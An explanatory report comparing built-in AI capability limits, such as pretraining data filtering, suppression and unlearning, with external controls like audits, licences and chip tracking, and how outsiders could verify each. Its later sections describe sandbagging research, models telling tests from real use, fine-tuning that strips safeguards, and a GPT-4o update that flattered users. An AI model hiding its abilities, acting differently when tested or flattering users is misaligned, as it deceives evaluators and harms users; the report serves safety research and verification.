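# Verifying Capability Limits Built into AI Systems, Compared with Regulation from Outside

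## Two ways to limit what an AI system can do

A capability limit restricts what an artificial intelligence (AI) system is able to do, as opposed to what it usually does. Engineers can build the limit into the system itself, through the numbers that make up the model, the chips it runs on, or a design that someone has proved will stay within bounds. Governments, or companies acting together, can instead leave the system as it is and restrict the people who build and run it through thresholds, licences, audits and inspections. Both kinds of proposal often address the same danger, such as a chatbot that could help an amateur make a biological weapon. In either case, verification is how people outside the company that made the system find out whether the limit is real without having to take the company's word for it.

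### How developers make a model

Most current AI systems rest on neural networks, which pass data through layers of simple processing units. Each connection between units has a strength, recorded as a number called a weight. A training procedure sets the weights, rather than a programmer. It shows the network an example, measures the error in the output, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error, and repeats this an enormous number of times.

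The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, divides AI development into stages. Developers first gather and clean a huge amount of text, images and other material, much of it from the internet. They then pretrain a model on billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a base model with broad knowledge but unrefined behaviour. Post-training refines the model, using methods that include fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples chosen for some purpose, such as reading X-rays. In reinforcement learning, people or software score the model's outputs, and the procedure adjusts the model's weights to favour outputs that score well. Finally, developers connect the model to other software, such as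 a chat window, web access and filters that block certain requests. The model and this software together form an AI system.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. People write it as a power of ten, such as 10^26, which is a hundred trillion trillion. Rule-makers like the figure because counting operations is easier than measuring an ability. But it has become a less reliable guide to ability because, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing while the model is in use.

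What a company does with a model's weights after training matters as much as how it trained them. It can keep them closed, on its own servers, and let customers send requests over the internet, or it can open them for download, after which anyone with suitable hardware can run the model, retrain it and pass it on. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only several months, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). An ability now found only in closed models may therefore appear within a year in models that anyone can download.

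### Inability and refusal

For safety purposes, a system's capability is what a determined person can get it to do with reasonable effort. This effort is called elicitation, and it covers clever prompts, extra tools and further training. A casual user who gets one poor answer learns very little about the system's capability.

A built-in limit is a property of the model, chip or design that makes the system unable to do something, whatever its user asks. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to build one by training several language models from scratch after removing documents about weapons-related biology from the training data. In the strictest version, a program removed every document containing two or more terms from a list that signalled such content. The idea is that a model cannot recite material it never saw, however cleverly someone words the question.

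An external control is a rule, audit, licence or inspection that binds the people who build or run a system and leaves the system unchanged. For example, a law might require developers to test how much each new model would help someone build a weapon of mass destruction, and forbid wide release until they have dealt with any serious risk. The law restricts what the owner may do with the model, but the test does not change the model's abilities.

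Training a model to refuse fits neither of these two definitions. Developers commonly fine-tune chatbots to turn down harmful requests. The refusals are stored in the weights, as a built-in limit would be, but the model keeps the ability to do what it refuses. O'Brien and colleagues quote a 2023 finding by Jain and colleagues that fine-tuning seldom alters what a model can do. It tends to add a thin "wrapper" over the old abilities, and a little more fine-tuning brings them back. O'Brien and colleagues also report that earlier methods applied after pretraining rarely survived more than a few dozen steps of hostile fine-tuning (a step is one small update to the weights), whereas the models that had never seen the biology texts resisted up to 10,000 steps.

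People remove models' safeguards in practice as well as in laboratories. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, count thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable their safeguards. Filters outside the model are even easier to get around once the weights are public, because whoever runs the model can leave them out.

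Refusals are still useful. A company with closed weights can stop a good deal of misuse by using refusals and filters together and closing abusive accounts. But these measures work only while the company keeps running them, so an outsider who relies on them is relying on the company's conduct, which is what external controls are meant to govern.

A claim that a model is "unable" to do something is nearly meaningless unless it specifies the attacker's resources. Casper and colleagues concede that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so the realistic aim is to make tampering take a lot of resources. This also applies to a model with gaps in its knowledge, because someone who has the missing texts can train it on them. A limit that stops a hobbyist with one graphics card might not stop a government laboratory.

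Some proposals combine the two approaches by legally requiring a built-in limit. Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, an essay that argues against building superintelligence, proposes a law capping the total computing behind any AI output at 10^27 operations and the rate of computing at 10^20 operations per second. Hardware would help enforce the law, for instance through chips that connect only to other chips on an approved list or stop when a renewable permit runs out.

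In early December 2026, the US Congress was considering a more modest measure, the Chip Security Act. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the act would direct the Commerce Department to require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which had not yet passed. A tracker does not by itself stop a chip from computing anything, so it is a built-in feature that supports an external control. Arrangements like these need separate checks on whether firms obey the law and whether the mechanism works. The second check matters because an industry group that includes Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, had called such tracking untested and possibly infeasible, though Nvidia has since announced that it will require some foreign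 customers to use its own tracking software.

### Who does the checking

How much can be verified about an AI system depends a good deal on which outside party is checking. A customer of a closed model sees only its answers and whatever the company chooses to publish. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that most assessments by independent experts today rely on much the same material. This material seldom reveals the exact conditions of a test or whether the company softened or withheld a bad result.

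Someone who downloads an open-weight model can also probe the weights directly and try to retrain them, but the download does not include the training data. Casper and colleagues observe that developers' documentation often omits how much material they filtered out, so the downloader may be able to test whether an ability is missing without knowing why.

Contracts can give auditors more access. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have secure access to model internals, training processes, the allocation of computing power, governance records and staff. They define four AI Assurance Levels for audits, ranging from the lowest, where auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, to the highest, where they could rule out any deception large enough to matter. The best current practice reaches level one, and Brundage and colleagues judge levels three and four not yet technically or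 organisationally feasible. An embedded evaluator, an independent expert who works inside a company with access close to an employee's, goes somewhat beyond an ordinary audit.

A regulator can demand records that customers would never see, but only those the legislature has empowered it to demand, and it has to understand what it receives. One reason Brundage and colleagues give for having private auditors as well is that governments may lack the necessary expertise, staff and speed.

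Verification is hardest for a rival state, which has no contract or jurisdiction and has reason to expect cheating. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) defines verification as checking that all parties follow the agreed rules. For work that uses thousands of AI chips over several months, it splits this into two tasks. The inspecting state has to confirm that the other side's declared computing complies with the rules, and that no undeclared computing is going on, perhaps in a secret data centre. A customer checking a product rarely faces the second problem.

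Baker and colleagues identify six largely independent sources of evidence that a state could use to check another's compliance: security features inside chips, devices that tap the traffic between chips, sensors that record things like power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and ordinary espionage. The last three are available now, but their reliability is uncertain. The hardware methods still need substantial research before they could withstand a determined state's attempts to get around them. Verification must also prevent inspectors from taking the other side's models, data or code.

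One party may therefore be able to check a limit that another must take on trust. O'Brien and colleagues published their models, code and data, so any competent laboratory can repeat the filtering and see what it removed. If a company with closed weights used the same filter, its customers would have to rely on the company's statement that it had done so.

### Was it installed, does it work, does it last?

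An outside party who hears of either kind of limit needs to know whether it was actually put in place, whether it works, and whether it lasts. These are separate questions, because evidence that settles one often has no bearing on the others.

Checking that a limit was installed mostly means examining records and history. A data filter is installed if the company ran it on the data that trained this particular model, rather than on a cleaner dataset kept for demonstration. A licence is installed if the law is in force and the company went through the procedure.

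To verify that a built-in limit works, testers have to establish that an ability is absent. This is difficult because a failed attempt to bring out the ability may only mean that they did not try hard enough. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also finds it increasingly common for models to distinguish test settings from real use, which could let a dangerous ability go undetected before release. External controls have a different weakness, which is that a company can comply fully with a rule that achieves nothing. Baker and colleagues note that even if one could establish beyond doubt that a developer trained a model with fewer than some number of operations, one would still need a separate analysis to learn whether that rule addresses the danger that motivated it.

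Open and closed models also differ in whether a company can withdraw them after release. In April 2025 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, updated its closed model GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model with over 3 million downloads a month, which the company could not have recalled in the same way because nobody can reach the copies. If a limit in an open model fails, the failure is permanent. However, the control that lets a company withdraw a bad update to a closed model also lets it remove a safeguard, and customers might not notice.

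External controls also become less effective over time. According to Brundage and colleagues, an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks because companies keep changing their models and the software around them. They propose that audit findings should lapse automatically once the assumptions behind them stop holding. Caps on computing weaken more slowly, but *How to not build AGI* acknowledges that they become harder to maintain as hardware gets cheaper and may need tightening as algorithms improve.

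### OpenAI's proposal of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, published *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how smart superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, may become relative to people. They argued that even a perfectly aligned system, one that shares its makers' aims, might escape human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. The limits could rise as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. Developers would also have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. At the first threshold, the test would be whether people can still monitor what the models do. To measure capability, Altman and Brockman favoured perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations.

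As written, these are external controls that govern when a company may continue building, and the statement describes no mechanism inside a model that would limit its abilities. Part of the motive is a verification problem, because OpenAI did not know whether other laboratories were meeting standards comparable to its own. It had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security, which put it at a competitive disadvantage.

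The statement does not name anyone who would find out whether the limits had been broken. In a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman called the proposal a high-level idea and granted that the details would matter a lot. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the missing details include how anyone would enforce the limits and what part governments might play. OpenAI did publish its own perplexity scores over time as a first step towards a shared measure, but they come from the company's internal code and outsiders cannot check them.

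## Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model

OpenAI's proposed ceilings would leave the models unchanged. A developer who wants the limit in the weights has to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model or remove it afterwards. Filtering removes documents on the dangerous subject before pretraining. Suppression trains the model against the subject during pretraining. Unlearning adjusts a finished model's weights to erase the subject. The methods differ greatly in how much work it takes to reverse them.

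### How each method works

During pretraining, a model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is a penalty that grows as the probability of the correct token shrinks, and each training step slightly adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. Facts about viruses end up in the weights because they help predict text about viruses.

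Filtering removes dangerous material from the data before pretraining. The developer builds a classifier, a program that scores each document for dangerous content, then picks a threshold, discards every document that scores above it, and pretrains the model as usual on the rest. Any classifier misses some dangerous documents and flags some harmless ones, and a stricter threshold misses fewer dangerous documents but discards more harmless ones. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, blanked out individual tokens instead of discarding whole documents, so a news story with one paragraph about a disease lost only that paragraph.

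In suppression, the training program runs some of the discarded documents through the model at regular intervals. It then uses gradient ascent, which adjusts the model's weights to raise the loss on this dangerous text instead of lowering it. Between these steps, ordinary pretraining on the remaining text continues to build the model's other abilities.

Unlearning applies similar pressure to a model that has already learned the subject. A widely used method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), fine-tunes the model so that dangerous text produces a random pattern of internal activity, while activity on harmless text stays roughly the same.

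Unlearning is the easiest method to undo because the knowledge is still in the model, beneath a thin correction like the "wrapper" that Jain and colleagues described. Rathi and Radford tested this with medical knowledge, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Right after unlearning with RMU, their models predicted medical text far worse than models trained on filtered data. But the RMU models improved steeply almost as soon as fine-tuning began, and at 1.8 billion parameters they needed one-thirteenth as many tokens to recover as models trained with medical tokens removed.

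Harmless retraining can have the same effect. O'Brien and colleagues tested circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous text. The protection quickly disappeared when they fine-tuned the treated models on ordinary encyclopedia articles, but their filtered models kept their protection.

Inventors of tamper-resistant methods often report that a safeguard withstood thousands or tens of thousands of hostile training examples. When other researchers attack these safeguards, the most that any has withstood is around several hundred training steps, according to Casper and colleagues. An outsider should therefore give little weight to resistance figures reported only by a method's inventors.

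### Deep Ignorance

*Deep Ignorance*, an August 2025 study by O'Brien and colleagues, is still the fullest public test of filtering. They used an existing language model to list suspicious terms from 24,453 documents on weapons-related biology. A text search flagged documents containing two or more of these terms and cleared the rest, about 92% of the pretraining collection. A classifier, a small language model fine-tuned on some 198,000 labelled documents, then judged the flagged documents by their meaning. Running the classifier took about 0.83% of the computing used to train a model.

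Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion excluded everything the text search had flagged. The strict and mild versions differed only in the last 50 billion, which were rich in scientific and instructional text. There, the mild version kept flagged documents that the classifier had cleared.

The usual test of filtering is a set of four-way multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. They removed questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone, and made a harder version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the alternatives. On the harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance. On tests of general knowledge, common sense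 and reading, they performed about as well as a model trained on unfiltered data.

The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on the weapons-related documents themselves. The training went through the documents twice, for a total of 305 million tokens, and the runs took about 17 hours on two high-end chips.

As O'Brien and colleagues say, this is still a modest amount of fine-tuning. Anyone who can run a hundred steps can run several thousand for little more money. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) put the computing cost of reversing the safeguard at under $100. The remaining obstacle is the data. The biology documents used in the attack come from a research collection that cost over $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material might be harder to assemble.

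An attacker can also supply the missing knowledge in the prompt instead of retraining the model. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and put the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models then answered well, much as the unfiltered model did. Circuit breaking stopped models from using the abstract, so it complements filtering. However, fine-tuning combined with a supplied passage defeated every defence in the study. Adding deliberately false biology to the training data did not help, and often raised the filtered models' scores.

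### DETER

If an attacker can teach a filtered model the missing subject in a day, a developer might try to make the model harder to teach. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried this in *DETER*. Like Rathi and Radford, they used medicine as the forbidden subject because small models learn enough of it to measure. They used a classifier to rank educational web pages by medical content, then removed the highest-ranked pages until a fifth of all tokens were gone. They set aside the most medical of the removed pages, which made up 5% of the original tokens, and took one step of gradient ascent on them after every 50 ordinary training steps.

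They then fine-tuned each model on medical research papers and counted the tokens it needed to predict unseen papers as well as a model trained on everything.

| Method | Tokens to recover, 113 million parameters | Tokens to recover, 1.03 billion parameters | Multiple of document filtering at 1.03 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.13 million | 0.10 million | 1 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.17 million | 0.15 million | 1.5 |
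| Token filtering | 0.16 million | 0.23 million | 2.2 |
| Document filtering with suppression (DETER) | 0.39 million | 2.09 million | 20.4 |

The advantage of suppression grew with each increase in model size, while RMU's results stayed close to those of plain filtering. Suppression also worked without filtering, at least in the smallest model, but less well than the two together.

Glarou and Jaggi point out that 2.09 million tokens is only 0.010% of the largest model's pretraining data, and every model they attacked eventually caught up. The figures cannot be compared with the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, because the models, the subject and the definition of recovery all differ. Matching an unfiltered model's average prediction of medical papers is a looser test than answering expert questions. On medical questions, the suppressed model still scored below the filtered one at the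 end of a longer attack, though by then the token-filtered model had matched the suppressed one.

Training software keeps a running history of past adjustments and uses it to shape the next one. When Glarou and Jaggi let pretraining and suppression share a history, the suppressed models looked much more ignorant of medicine at the end of pretraining than when the histories were separate. Nearly all of that difference vanished within the first few steps of fine-tuning, and sharing a history did far more damage to the models' knowledge of biology. A tester who only questioned the finished models, without fine-tuning them, would therefore have preferred the weaker safeguard.

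### Larger models

The largest model in these experiments has 6.9 billion parameters, while OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b has roughly 120 billion. The trends so far are good, but they are only part of the evidence on whether filtering still works at that size.

Rathi and Radford trained models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and found that filtering hurt the larger ones more. Their largest token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. With document filtering, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. The filtered models scored near chance on medical licensing questions. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, tested models of up to 5 billion parameters and also found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened with size. They suggest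 that small models learn mostly general features of language, which they can get from any text, while larger ones also learn the specialist content that a filter can withhold.

Maiwald and colleagues, including researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, found the same pattern in protein language models, which learn from amino acid sequences and help biologists predict the effects of mutations. They withheld viral proteins from the training data of models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. This made the models worse at predicting viral proteins, with a greater loss in larger models, and barely changed how well they predicted other proteins. Fine-tuning on the withheld sequences, most of which are public, restored the lost performance for less than $80 even in the largest model. Training the filtered model only on laboratory results for non-viral proteins closed 63% of its original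 gap in predicting viral mutations, so even permitted data can bring back part of a withheld ability.

The studies disagree about how the amount of fine-tuning needed to recover filtered knowledge changes with model size. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed fewer fine-tuning tokens as a share of their pretraining, while Maiwald and colleagues found that they needed more. This may be because Rathi and Radford gave larger models more pretraining data, while Maiwald and colleagues gave every size the same amount. If Rathi and Radford's trend holds, undoing a filter will take relatively less fine-tuning as models become larger and more dangerous.

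There is also reason to expect the trend to reverse. Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous subject from the few examples a filter misses. They point out that OpenAI's GPT-2, trained on English web pages, learned some basic French from stray French phrases. Kyle O'Brien, co-lead of *Deep Ignorance*, writes that aggressive filtering may work for a time but will stop working as models improve, and he worries that companies are treating it as a robust solution.

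There is less evidence from the companies' own models. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) filtered material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of a model's pretraining data (*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*). This cut the model's accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities by 33% relative to the random-guessing baseline and preserved its useful abilities. If the 33% is measured from that baseline, the model kept about two-thirds of its advantage over guessing.

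### Hacking and search

Filtering suits biology because dangerous biological work depends on precise facts that appear in a small share of documents. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering out toxic language has been less successful because offensive text requires no specialist facts. Some models filtered for toxic language became easier to manipulate with clever prompts.

Hacking ability is harder to filter out, because finding a flaw in a program to exploit it takes much the same skill as finding it to fix it, and models acquire that skill from code in general. A developer could delete every document about computer attacks and still produce a model that can work them out. Casper and colleagues list this as an open problem, along with the wider question of whether dangerous abilities can emerge from training data that a filter has rightly approved. Removing coding skill would also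 be commercially difficult, because, as the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes, strong coding ability is highly valuable to legitimate customers.

Roland and colleagues included cybersecurity among the subjects they separated out, but their material was academic papers, and they measured how well a model predicted the text. A model that predicts security papers poorly may still be able to break into a computer. Anthropic, which had staff on the project, concedes in its account of the research that some abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them cleanly.

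Search tools raise the open-book problem again, since a model that can browse the web can fetch the passage itself. O'Brien and colleagues reply that if a search can find the information, the user could have found it without the model. That is a fair reply for a single fact, but it is less convincing for a task that requires finding and combining dozens of papers, which a novice may be unable to do. Human experts search their own field better than novices do, so a model that lacks the knowledge might also search badly, but Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models.

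Before releasing its gpt-oss models, OpenAI tested them with something close to a combined attack. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible at hacking and, with web browsing, at biology. The fine-tuned models were less capable than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below its "High" risk level in both areas. In biology, they were at most slightly more capable than other open models. These results helped persuade OpenAI to release the weights. The study provides little support for filtering, though. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology out of the pretraining data, and Casper and colleagues cite the study as a case where filtering was ineffective.

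### The cost to legitimate users

Removing dangerous knowledge from a model may also make it less useful to experts such as toxicologists. In *Deep Ignorance* the text search discarded over 8% of pretraining documents, many of them harmless, and O'Brien and colleagues accept that this could have effects that standard tests miss. Rathi and Radford found that removing medicine slightly reduced their models' knowledge of biology, and that stricter thresholds lowered performance across the board. In DETER's largest model, filtering alone raised the loss by 1.27 on medical questions and 0.44 on biology questions, while suppression raised it by 4.09 and 0.59. That tradeoff looks good for the general public but poor for a biologist.

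Roland and colleagues offer a way to serve both groups with a method called GRAM, which adds a small module to each layer of the network for each sensitive subject. When a batch of virology text comes up in training, GRAM always updates the virology module and only sometimes updates the shared core, so the specialist knowledge collects in the module. Deleting the module leaves a model that behaves much like one trained on filtered data. One training run yields every combination of subjects, while filtering would need a separate run for each. GRAM also works better than filtering when labels are missing. With only half the training data labelled by subject, the GRAM model without the module did about as well on the removed subjects as an ordinary model given 60% of the training. A model trained on filtered data did about as well as one given 85%, because unlabelled documents pass through the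 filter.

GRAM is only partly a built-in limit when a model runs on the company's own servers. The modules still exist, and the company decides which customers get them, so outsiders must still rely on the company's conduct. The limit stays with a model after its weights are released only if the company deletes the modules first. Anthropic has not applied GRAM to any Claude model or tested it at the scale of its leading models.

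Filtering could also harm people with no interest in dangerous subjects. *Position* (2026), a paper on the misuse of alignment methods, points out that keyword filters can remove information about a historical event from a model's knowledge as easily as information about a pathogen. If someone filters a public dataset this way, other developers who train on it will inherit the gap without knowing.

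### What an outsider would need to see

To confirm that a developer filtered its training data, an outsider would need the filter (the list of terms, the classifier and the threshold) and a record of what it removed. They would also need to see the data from every later stage of training, because a small amount of specialist text added afterwards can undo the filter's effect. And they would need a way to show that the released weights were trained on that data, such as the cryptographic training records that Casper and colleagues describe as a line of research.

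Developers of commercial models publish very little about how they filter training data. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI, in its documentation for gpt-oss, said it had filtered harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge. But O'Brien and colleagues found that none of the developers who mentioned such filtering gave precise details of what they removed, how they removed it, or how they judged success. Without those details, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether filtering failed in gpt-oss because the method is weak or because the company removed too little. Stella Biderman, one of the *Deep Ignorance* researchers, told Fortune that companies avoid revealing details of their pretraining because of competition and copyright concerns.

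Safety is another, better reason for secrecy, because the removed documents together amount to a course in the dangerous subject. O'Brien and colleagues held back the documents they had removed, and Maiwald and colleagues released neither their models nor the withheld data. For dangerous subjects, confidential inspection by a trusted party is therefore a better and more realistic standard than full publication.

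Even then, someone has to show that the filter made a difference. The researchers in the experiments above could do so because they trained an unfiltered version of each model for comparison. Commercial developers rarely have one, since it would mean paying for a second full training run. Evo 2, an open model trained on genomes, also lacks this comparison. Its developers left out viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and other scientists later improved some of its dual-use abilities by fine-tuning it on the missing genomes. Maiwald and colleagues observe that nobody can say how much of the lost ability came back, because nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have performed without the filter.

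## Testing whether a capability is really absent

Few commercial developers train an unfiltered version of a filtered model for comparison, so outsiders checking whether an ability is missing usually have to test the finished model alone. If the model succeeds at a task such as breaking into a practice computer, it has the ability. If it fails, the ability may be missing, but the testers may also have prompted it badly or stopped too soon, their software may have been faulty, or the model may have performed below its ability.

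### How effort changes a score

Faulty software can greatly distort a score. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity tests, describes a run in which OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.3% on 2,189 multiple-choice questions. The test allowed five tokens per answer, but the server rejected any limit below 16, so every question produced an error message. The scoring program searched the error messages for the letters A to D and occasionally found the right one. With a limit of 16 tokens, the model scored 81.4%.

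A test that runs properly can still cut the model off too early. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports tests that gave models far more tokens than published tests usually allow. On FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, raising the limit from the usual 1 million tokens per attempt to 10 million increased the average score by 11.7 percentage points. The extra tokens barely helped on a medical test and two software tests. On the institute's 71 hacking challenges, the scores of all ten models were still rising at the limit of 50 million tokens, so the test did not find the ceiling for any of them.

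Feedback can also raise a model's score. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit answers repeatedly on Humanity's Last Exam, a test across many academic fields. The extra tries added 9.3 points when the models got no feedback and 25.2 points when they learned whether each answer was right. Hackers get this kind of feedback automatically, because they can see whether a break-in worked.

According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), the AI evaluator METR found in 2024 that better elicitation made much more difference on some tasks than a newer version of the model. A developer's own test result is therefore a lower bound on the capability others might elicit. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) argues that developers should publish such results as lower bounds, along with the test conditions.

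### What 300 failures prove

Suppose a model fails the same kind of task 300 times in a row. If the attempts are independent and each has a chance p of succeeding, the chance of 300 straight failures is (1 − p)^300. The 95% upper confidence bound on p is the value that makes this equal to 0.05, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or about 0.99%. Dividing 3 by the number of failures gives approximately the same bound, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 straight failures.

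A bound of 1% may not be reassuring. A model that succeeds 0.5% of the time has a 22% chance of failing all 300 trials. An attacker who could make 1,000 attempts with that model and recognise a success would have a better than 99% chance of getting at least one.

Test runs are seldom fully independent either. If a model failed all five attempts at each of 71 challenges, treating the 355 runs as independent would put the bound at about 0.8%. But attempts at the same challenge tend to succeed or fail together. If they always did, the testers would have only 71 independent observations, and the bound would be about 4%.

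The biggest limitation is that p is specific to one kind of prompt, one set of tools and one token budget. A better prompt gives a different p, which neither the 300 failures nor more trials of the same kind can bound.

### The inability argument

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. An inability argument is a safety case based on the system lacking dangerous abilities. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), by researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK institute, sets out an inability argument for hacking. The developer lists the ways a model could cause serious harm, designs tasks to stand in for them, chooses test conditions, and uses the results to argue that the model is safe.

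Tests show that a dangerous capability is absent only if three premises hold. The tests must cover the routes to harm that matter. A model that fails a stand-in task must also be unable to do the real task, so the stand-in must not be harder. And the testers must draw out the model's capabilities at least as well as an attacker would. This last premise is hard to establish for an open-weight model, since attackers will have years to work on it with tools that did not exist when the developer tested it.

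Developers can make some of this easier by comparing a new model with an older one that they have already judged safe to release. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes this method. If the new model scores consistently lower under the same conditions, developers can infer that it is no more dangerous. The method works only for models behind the frontier.

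*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that early safety cases would rely on models being unable to do dangerous things, but that models would eventually gain those abilities and developers would have to argue instead that they would not cause unacceptable harm. The leading models may already have dangerous hacking abilities. McFadyen and colleagues report that a version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the UK institute's simulated network attacks in full. But the developer of a model with a built-in limit cannot switch to arguing that the ability is safe, because the limit is itself a claim that the model lacks the ability.

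### A trial with 153 novices

Testers can rely less on stand-in tasks by measuring whether a model helps people do something close to the feared activity. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 77 had the internet and leading AI models, with the companies' safety filters switched off, and the other 76 people had only the internet. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without instruction on tasks that together model how a laboratory makes a virus from its genetic sequence.

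Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, which was the main measure. That difference is well within chance. More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), and the AI group tended to get further through each procedure. In an analysis devised after the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

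The result is weak evidence that the capability is absent. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few participants succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion. The trial was easier than a real attack in that it supplied materials and equipment an attacker would have to obtain. But the participants were inexpert users of AI, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image for a model to examine. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case.

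Trials like this are also slow and expensive. Participants attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory, for a total of more than 22,000 paid hours. Two coordinators collected the samples, and other staff assessed them without knowing who had used AI. In February 2026, the month the results appeared, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the third successor to the Opus 4 model available when the trial began. A developer could not run a study of this size before every release, and the results would often be out of date by the time they were ready.

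### Models that underperform

All of these methods assume that the model performs as well as it can. Researchers call it sandbagging when a model hides its true capabilities. *AI Sandbagging*, an early study, found that language models could hide chosen abilities on tests and aim for particular scores. A developer might make a model sandbag on purpose, much as Volkswagen hid its cars' emissions from inspectors. It could also happen by accident, for instance when shallow unlearning hides an ability that the developer meant to remove.

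Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, built models that showed certain abilities only when the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover those abilities without it. Fine-tuning on a single good example often recovered most of the hidden performance on tasks that required a long answer, such as a computer program, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Reinforcement learning often worked when the researchers lacked good examples but could recognise a good answer. The researchers expect fine-tuning to be less reliable if a model's hidden abilities exceed those of the people writing the examples.

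*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors could find models that were hiding abilities. Unlike earlier testers, the auditors did not know in advance which models these were. In the study, led by the UK AI Security Institute, one team prepared five models, two of which hid abilities on some tests. The other three were honest, but two of them had harmless quirks, such as overusing double negatives. A second team had 160 person-hours to find the underperformers without training the models, then another 80 in which it could fine-tune them.

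| Model | Hiding an ability? | Testers' estimate before fine-tuning | Testers' estimate with fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baobab | No | 92% | 92% |
| Cedar | Yes | 25% | 96% |
| Maple | No | 91% | 49% |
| Oak | Yes | 93% | 49% |
| Yew | No | 95% | 95% |

The estimates are the testers' probabilities that each model was hiding something. Before fine-tuning, the testers were right about one model in five, and they recommended Cedar as the only one fit to release. Yew was a copy of a small, trusted model that the other team had padded to look larger, so its ordinary weakness looked suspicious. Probes, which check a model's internal activity for signs of deception, correctly flagged Cedar but also reacted to the double negatives, and the testers did not trust them.

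Fine-tuning on one correct answer revealed that Cedar was hiding capabilities. The testers ran out of time to try this on Oak's hacking tasks, the only tasks on which Oak was hiding anything. Taylor and colleagues later did, and Oak's score rose by about 35 points. Honest models sometimes improved too, by 10 points in one case, so a higher score after fine-tuning does not prove that a model was hiding something. An outsider who only wants to know how capable a model can become does not need to know whether it was hiding anything.

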